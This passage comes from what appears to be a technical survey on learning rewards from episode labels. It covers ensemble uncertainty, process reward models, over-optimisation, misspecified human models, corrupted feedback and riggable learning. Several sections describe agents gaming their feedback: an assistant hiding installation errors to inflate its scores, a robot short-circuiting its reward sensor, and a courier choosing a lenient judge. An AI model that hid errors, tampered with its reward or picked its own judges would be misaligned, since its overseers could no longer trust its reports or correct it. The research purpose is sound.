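$$-\beta\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-G_m/\beta}\Big),$$

where a smaller $\beta$ makes shifts cheaper and the agent more cautious. As $\beta$ grows, the value approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest prediction. For a Gaussian belief it equals $\bar G - u^2/2\beta$, which is the penalty above with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$. Reversing the signs inside and outside the logarithm gives a matching bonus, $\bar G + u^2/2\beta$.

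The Gaussian shortcut can give a value lower than any network's prediction. For example, if eight of ten networks predict a return of 10 and two predict 0, the mean is 8. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives 1.6, but the shortcut gives −0.9.

Xu and colleagues sent a comparison to a slower but more accurate language model when their reward model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty with a single network whose last layer measures distance from the training data. This separates unfamiliar comparisons, where a better judge can help, from comparisons between similarly good options, where it may not. The table gives the accuracy on two sets of comparisons.

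| | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| Sending the most uncertain 42–44% | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Sending the same number at random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| Sending everything | 92.3% | 88.1% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the uncertain cases could go to people instead. The result depends on how good the uncertainty estimate is. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and choosing queries by uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random.

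### Learning to be cautious

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested whether a penalty-like rule could produce cautious behavior that was not explicitly programmed. Their agent trains an ensemble of reward models on familiar situations, then chooses a policy for unfamiliar ones without further feedback. In each round of planning, it draws $N$ reward functions from the ensemble, picks the $k$ under which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy against their average. The agent therefore plans for the average of all the sampled reward functions when $k = N$, and for the worst of 20 when $k = 1$ and $N = 20$.

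In the simplest task, the agent saw a handwritten digit and chose one of eleven actions. Naming the digit correctly earned 1, naming it wrongly earned 0, and the eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. Each choice was a complete episode, so the reward was in effect an episode score. The agent then saw pictures of clothes and letters.

| | Asked for help: clothes | Asked for help: letters |
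|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20, one policy for all images | 29% | 3–6% (range over images and settings not separated) |
| 1-of-20, planning for each image separately | 89% | 68% |

The range for letters covers agents with several settings of $k$ and $N$. Planning for each picture separately has a larger effect because the agent can then pick the worst reward functions for that picture, instead of one set for the whole collection. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothes. Caution did little harm on familiar cases, and every agent named at least 96.9% of the digits correctly. The letters that the 1-of-20 agent still tried to name tended to look like digits, such as "o" and "s".

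In a harder version, help was sometimes unavailable, and asking for it at those times earned less than any other action. The cautious agents asked only when help was available and otherwise chose answers with smaller penalties for being wrong. But when the networks had trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, planning for the worst case did not make the agents cautious, because the networks had not seen enough examples to learn that asking for help reliably earned a reward. With 10% of the digits, the agents were cautious again.

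The last task was a driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, where hitting one lost points. In the test, they also appeared on the road. Agents that planned for the average drove at nearly full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some networks in the ensemble predicted that hitting obstacles on the road would also lose points, and the cautious agents gave those networks more influence. If none of the networks had predicted this, the same cautious planning would not have favored slowing down.

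These problems are small. The planner keeps a separate entry for every state, has to evaluate its policy exactly, and assumes that the agent knows the transitions.

### Scoring finished answers and single steps

A single judgment of a language model's finished answer is also an episode label. An outcome reward model predicts that judgment from the complete answer. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so it can help locate a mistake or stop a poor attempt early.

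People can label the steps, but a program can also estimate the labels from final verdicts. It stops an answer after a step, has a language model finish it $N$ times, and labels the step $K/N$, where $K$ is the number of correct results. Restarting partway through is easy with text but harder with a physical task such as folding a shirt. The label estimates the chance of eventual success, so a step's own effect is the change from the previous step's label, as in RUDDER.

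The label also depends on which model writes the continuations. A strong model may recover from a step that a weaker one would not, so a process reward model trained on the strong model's results will overrate the weaker model's work. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from the error due to limited data and introduces a method, BayesianPRM, that addresses both.

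It attaches several reward heads to one language model. Each head includes a small random network that never changes, which helps to keep the predictions different. The method then weights the heads in two stages. If head $m$ predicts a success rate $r_m$, its weight after the first stage is

$$\alpha_m \propto \big[r_m^{K}(1-r_m)^{N-K}\big]^{1/\beta_1}.$$

With $\beta_1 = 1$, this is Bayes' rule with equal prior weights. New answers have no continuations to count, so a second network learns to predict the weights from the text and the heads' scores. The second stage multiplies each weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta_2}$ to favour lower predictions, then rescales the weights.

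For example, suppose two heads predict success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, and two of four continuations succeed. The plain average is 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the heads weights of 0.31 and 0.69, which lowers the estimate to 0.52. With $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the second stage lowers it further, to 0.47.

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions about images, including mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model generated 16 answers to each question, and the reward model chose one. The table gives averages over the four sets. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted and measured success rates, so lower is better.

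| Method | Brier score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | – | 51.8% |
| Most common of 16 answers | – | 54.3% |
| Standard process reward model | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM, which predicts a distribution for each step | 0.225 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 56.5% |

The predictions improved clearly, but the choice of answers improved by only 1.5 percentage points over the standard model. Removing either stage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points on each set, about as much as results varied between training runs. The second stage also can't correct an overestimate that all the heads share, because its weighted average can't fall below the lowest head's prediction.

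### Do penalties prevent over-optimisation?

A policy that trains for long enough against a learned reward can keep raising its score while its real performance stalls or falls. This form of reward hacking is called over-optimisation. Maximising the average reward under a correct belief would not cause it, and the earlier linearity result implies that an agent expecting no more labels should do exactly that, with no penalty for uncertainty unless it is averse to risk. But an ensemble's mean only approximates that average, and a policy that searches for high scores will tend to find the places where the ensemble's mean is too high.

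Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for an agent that picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates. If the error of the mean has variance $v$ and no unusually heavy tails, the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true value by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant bias. For the ten correlated networks above and 32 candidates, this bound is about 2.5, or eight times the spread. Subtracting a multiple of the spread does not correct the part of this error that the networks share.

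Hahami and colleagues describe two earlier studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that using an ensemble's lowest prediction or penalising variance reduced reward hacking in language models, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped but that their members could share failures. Using the lowest prediction works as long as at least one network does not overrate the answer, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that it can be so cautious that performance falls. Newer designs, such as *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), have one model predict a distribution of rewards and subtract a measure of its uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the final layer's weights as random for a similar purpose.

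Afrin and Shihab's own test was less favourable to penalties. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and each rule chose one answer per problem. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems.

| Rule | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Plain mean of five | 12 |
| Mean with uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Lowest of five | 13 |

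One extra correct answer is no evidence that a penalty helps. Averaging did help. Across all possible panels, averaging five models picked correct answers slightly more often than using a single model, and overestimated the quality of the picked answers much less. The test used one task and an answer-writing model that got only 3% of its attempts right, so a penalty might do better elsewhere.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on fixed data can amplify reward hacking when the model later learns online. Its policy maximised the ensemble's mean and quickly found answers that some of the networks, but not all, scored too highly. Overall, the case for averaging several reward models is stronger than the case for also adding a penalty.

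### Uncertainty outside the policy's state

In most of these systems, the policy's state doesn't include the uncertainty about the reward. Its input is the robot's surroundings or the user's prompt, and the ensemble's mean and spread affect only the reward it trains on. As in the two-stage design described earlier, the policy therefore can't plan to try something and then change its behavior based on the label.

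An ensemble could support such a plan if the agent gave each network a probability $b_m$, updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every label and included them in the policy's input. For example, three networks could start with equal probabilities and predict the returns of episodes A and B from the table above. The first network predicts 5 for A and 1 for B, the second predicts 6 and 5, and the third predicts 7 and 9. The person is equally likely to call an episode good or bad if its return is 5, and the logistic curve gives the probabilities for other returns.

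| | Expected return of A | Expected return of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any label | 6 | 5 |
| After a good label for B | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| After a bad label for B | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The two labels are equally likely. If the agent tries B once and then repeats whichever episode looks better, it expects 5 in the first episode and about 6.5 in each later one. Over four episodes, that totals 24.4, compared with 24 for always choosing A. With only one episode left, it should choose A. Like the courier, the agent explores only when there is time to benefit, without anyone having to set an exploration bonus or a schedule for reducing it.

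This approach treats the ensemble as a complete list of candidate reward functions. Three networks, or even thirty, are a very short list, and the labels can only shift probability among them. If every network is wrong about wet lawns, the agent also has to retrain the networks or add new ones, and a policy that takes the old probabilities as input must then learn what the new probabilities mean.

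## When labels are wrong or the agent can influence them

A label can expose a mistake that every reward model in an ensemble shares, but only if the agent interprets the label correctly. The agent's model of how labels relate to the reward may be wrong, the person may have seen only part of the episode, or a fault may alter the label before it reaches the agent. The agent may also be able to choose its own evidence, for example by picking who judges it. In each case, the agent can become very sure of the wrong reward.

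### Trusting labels too much

Suppose the courier's garden labels are right only 60% of the time, but the courier treats them as 90% accurate. The table compares how strongly it believes that the owner does not mind with how strongly it should believe this, given the labels' true accuracy.

| Good labels in a row | Courier's belief | Garden's worth under that belief | Justified belief | Garden's worth under that belief |
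|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 9.8 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 10.0 | 0.77 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 10.0 | 0.84 | 6.7 |

The road is worth 6, so the courier should prefer the garden only after four good labels in a row, but it does so after one. If it tries the garden once and then commits to a route, it expects 7 on each later morning but gets 4 on average, because the garden is really worth 2 after a good label and the courier takes the road for 6 after a bad one.

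These labels are still right more often than not, so the courier's belief would eventually become correct if it kept receiving them. Labels that are wrong more often than right are worse. Suppose the owner minds but is polite, and calls six garden trips in ten good. If the courier starts from a belief of 0.5, its odds that the owner does not mind are 81 to 1 after ten typical labels and about 3.5 billion to 1 after fifty. This is because 60% good labels is closer to the 90% the courier expects from an owner who does not mind than to the 10% it expects from one who does.

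A wrong model can also stop an agent from trying the action that would correct it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes a language model that assumes that if fluent falsehoods win approval with probability $\theta$, truthful answers win it with probability $1-\theta$. Suppose the real rates are 60% for falsehoods and 90% for truthful answers. A language model that has given only falsehoods so far estimates $\theta$ at 0.6, predicts 40% approval for truthful answers and keeps giving falsehoods. All its further labels are then for falsehoods, so its estimate of $\theta$ stays near 0.6.

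How much a small error in the model of the person affects the inferred reward depends on the error's form. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in human behaviour that can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so a better model gives a tighter limit on the reward error.

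*Human irrationality* (2021) found that using a wrong model of the person harmed reward inference much more than the person's biases did. For instance, someone who plans only a few steps ahead may head for a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. A robot that assumes the person considered both will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits buys the one in flashy packaging, and the robot learns that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot's beliefs shift strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Similarly, someone who calls a slow fold "good" may not know that the robot could have folded faster.

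One fix is to treat the labels' accuracy as unknown too. Suppose the courier starts out thinking that accuracies of 90% and 60% are equally likely, then receives six "good" labels and four "bad" ones for the garden. That mixture is 32 times as probable at 60% accuracy as at 90%. Its belief that the owner does not mind therefore rises only to 0.70, instead of 0.988, and the courier stays on the road.

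This works only if the person's real habits are among the possibilities the courier considers, and the courier can't distinguish some habits using labels alone. An owner who does not mind and gives 60% accurate labels calls six trips in ten good, and so does the polite owner who minds. To distinguish them, the courier would need labels for trips whose value it already knows, such as one where it plainly trampled the flowers. Even then, the owner might be frank about trampled flowers and polite about everything else.

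### What the person did not see

The polite owner saw the whole trip, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who see only part of an episode and have to guess the rest. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. The paper's labels are comparisons, but the problem is the same with scores.

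Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log is blank, the person thinks the assistant is equally likely to have hidden a failure or to have never tried, and never trying would be worth 0.

| Outcome | True value | Log | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Fails, error visible | −3 | Error | −3 |
| Fails, error hidden | −5 | Blank | −2.5 |

An assistant that shows its errors gets an average score of 1.5, which is also its true value. One that hides them gets 1.75, but its true value is 0.5. Training on these scores therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, training teaches it to show them only if the person thinks there is more than a 60% chance that a blank log means a hidden failure. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of a similar task, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where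 their theory predicted.

They call this deceptive inflation. A suspicious person can cause a different problem, which they call overjustification. Suppose a second program installs silently when it works, and the person dislikes long logs but suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant then learns to produce a long log to prove that it did the work. If the person is too trusting, the assistant learns to skip the installation, because silence earns nearly the same score as success.

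A short calculation explains why these are the only two possibilities. Let $E^+$ be the amount by which the person overestimates an episode's return and $E^-$ the amount by which they underestimate it. The return as the person sees it is then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = G(\tau) + E^+(\tau) - E^-(\tau).$$

A policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse must, on average, produce more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues proved this for cases where the same events always produce the same observations.

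An agent that knows what the person believes can correct for those beliefs, though some ambiguity may remain. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hid errors. Suppose the person thinks both cases are equally likely and values each at 6. The labels depend only on the average, so they would be the same if success were worth 106 with errors hidden and −94 without. An agent that settled on those values would always hide errors. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy looks best.

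Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated settings. Standard learning never found the best policy, while learning with the correct model of the person's beliefs found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the labels did not rule out a wrong answer, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

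*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes episodes by a list of features, because specifying a person's probability for every possible sequence of events is unrealistic. The paper cites an experiment in which people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it, and gave good feedback. An agent that knew what those people believed could attribute the feedback to grasping the ball rather than to putting the hand in front of it.

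In their model, feature $i$ has reward $R_i$, the episode contains an amount $\lambda_i$ of it, and the person believes they saw an amount $\epsilon_i$:

$$\text{true return} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i.$$

The agent finds rewards that fit the scores using $\epsilon$, then calculates returns using $\lambda$. Suppose valid code is worth 3 and a security hole is worth −8, but the person misses the hole in one program and scores that program 3. If they never notice a hole, their scores fit any value for security holes, including a positive one. If they notice the hole in a second program and score that program −5, the agent can infer that a hole is worth −8 and that the first program was also worth −5.

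The labels determine the return if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person believes they saw. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. The agent doesn't need the person's exact list of features. A richer list also works if it is complete and can represent every return function and set of scores that the true list can. But a richer list leaves at least as much ambiguity, so it may need more varied labels. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal features of large pre-trained models, but their work is theoretical and includes no experiments. The method also requires the agent to know about the hole that the person missed.

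People's judgements also depend on what they think an agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which a person prefers one path because they assume the trained agent will behave optimally. If the agent is less capable than that, training on this preference can lead to catastrophe. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

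When the learner has the limited view, its reward model needs information about earlier events, as in the soup delivery. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) supplies this information through the agent's belief about the hidden state, but errors in that belief affect the learned reward.

### Corrupted feedback

Feedback can also go wrong after the person has given it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. They write the observed reward in state $s$ as

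$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

where $\dot R$ is the true reward and $C_s$ describes how that state distorts it. Repeated visits don't help, because the shower produces the same false reading each time.

If every distortion is possible, the agent can't learn the true reward $\dot R$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, any observations that fit $\dot R$ also fit the reversed reward $1-\dot R$ with a different distortion. The agent behaves identically in both cases, and its total rewards in the two add up to a constant, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Everitt and colleagues proved that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

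In some constructed problems, a Bayesian agent trying to maximise the true reward can do almost as badly as possible even when it knows that at most two states are corrupt. With ten risky states, it can lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one that seems best, but the same observations are possible in a world where that state's observed reward is false, and further visits won't reveal the error. This is a worst case, and the agent's choice may still be the best on average under its prior.

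The difficulty arises because the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues address this with decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of which distorts feedback. In both rooms, the robot receives a report that the first room is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. At least one report is correct and the two agree, so the robot knows both values. If the robot had instead learned about each room only while in it, and received the same values of 0 and 1, the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

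More generally, suppose at most $q$ places distort feedback. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can receive reports about that state in a place known to be safe. Reports from more than $2q$ places are also enough, because the majority must then be right.

Episode labels suit this arrangement well because a person can judge a recording after the robot has returned to the laboratory, where the shower's fault can't affect the label. Everitt and colleagues consider occasional careful evaluations of this kind one of the safer ways to teach an agent. However, their guarantee assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives the judgement, so it doesn't cover errors that depend on what the person is judging. A log with its error messages removed looks just as good in the laboratory as it does elsewhere, and a majority vote among its readers won't recover the missing messages.

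If decoupled labels are unavailable, the agent can choose at random among options that look good enough, a method called quantilisation. Suppose 100 routes look excellent and two of them have false readings. A random choice picks one of these 2% of the time, whereas an agent that always takes the highest reading may pick one every time. The method helps only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

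### When the agent can choose its judge

Suppose the courier can choose who labels a garden trip. The owner's labels are 90% accurate, but a neighbour calls every trip good. The courier's update rule treats both people's labels as 90% accurate, even though the courier has learned to predict that the neighbour will always say "good".

| Who labels the first garden trip | Belief afterwards | Reward the courier expects per later morning | Average reward it gets |
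|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.9 or 0.1, equally often | 7 | 7 |
| Neighbour | Always 0.9 | 8 | 0 |

The courier therefore prefers the neighbour. It then takes the garden every morning, which is worth 0 on average because the neighbour's label carries no information, whereas the road would have earned 6.

A simple test detects the problem. The belief that the agent expects to hold after a label must equal the belief it holds now:

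$$\sum_y P(y)\, B(b,\tau,y) = b.$$

For the owner's label, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches the starting belief. For the neighbour's label, it is 0.9.

A Bayesian agent passes the test automatically if it uses the same label model to predict labels and to learn from them. If the courier thought the neighbour was 90% accurate, it would expect a good label half the time and see no advantage in asking the neighbour. In practice, the two models could easily differ. A policy trained by trial and error, with the belief as an input, can learn how often each judge really says "good" while the engineers' update rule stays the same.

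*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability after every complete history. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and unriggable otherwise.

Armstrong illustrates rigging with a household robot whose task is either cooking or washing. Preparing two pizzas is worth 1 if the task is cooking, and each turn subtracts 0.05 under either task. One lever sets the task to cooking and another to washing. The robot considers both tasks equally likely until it reaches a lever. It scores the whole episode using the beliefs it holds at the end.

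| Plan | Robot's own score | Value if the task is cooking | Value if the task is washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then stop | 0.45 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Cook, then go to the cooking lever | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The robot goes to the lever only because doing so makes its earlier cooking count for more, even though the detour lowers its reward under both tasks. If an owner who knew the right task stood in place of the levers, the robot would have a legitimate reason to go there before starting work. Armstrong and colleagues proved that any riggable process can produce this kind of guaranteed loss under some relabeling of its reward functions.

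### Passing the test without learning anything

Suppose a second neighbour labels the trip by tossing a coin. The courier's belief moves to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so the average belief stays at 0.5 and the process passes the test. The courier expects 7 per later morning, as it would with the owner, but it gets 0 in the garden after heads and 6 on the road after tails, an average of 3. If this neighbour lived closer than the owner, the courier would ask the neighbour instead of the owner.

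Armstrong and colleagues give a more extreme example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are equally likely to be the rewarded side whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

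They therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change determine the probabilities of the reward functions, and the agent only infers those facts. The owner's attitude to the garden is such a fact, but the neighbour's coin toss gives no information about it. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

### Remedies and their limits

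The most direct remedy is a correct label model for each judge. If the courier's update rule gives the neighbour's "good" the same probability under both candidates, the label leaves the belief at 0.5 and the courier gains nothing by asking for it. But the engineers would have to accurately model every judge and every way the agent might affect them. A policy that trains for long enough tends to find the errors in a reward model, and it could find the errors in a label model the same way.

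Another remedy is to base the reward on what a person would have said if the agent had behaved in some default way. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write that reward function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the one that would have been there had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because it can't learn from its own note what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

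They tested this idea in a small grid world where an agent asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching a pile of money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The standard agent accepts the first answer it receives. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received if it had gone to the mother, and the researchers counted that answer as correct.

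| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

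In the first two cases, the agents already know what both parents would say. In the first, the standard agent still walks to the mother, because its reward function can change only when it hears her answer. In the second, it avoids both parents because their answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. The third process is unriggable, but the agent still chooses the most convenient source.

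The counterfactual agent has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers used its default source to define the right answer. Outside a grid world, someone must choose a default that produces good labels, and the agent must work out what would have happened under it. An uninfluenceable learning process can also be useless. For example, the agent could learn what the owner wants and do the opposite, or it could never learn anything.

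More simply, engineers can themselves choose who judges each episode and which recordings the judges see. The courier can then no longer choose the neighbour, but the agent still controls what happens in the episode, so the software assistant could still hide its errors.

Making the learning process uninfluenceable also conflicts with being able to correct it later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the engineers keep the ability to repair a bad label model, the agent may be able to influence when and how they use it. Without that ability, they have to get the label model right before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable but still easy to specify and change.
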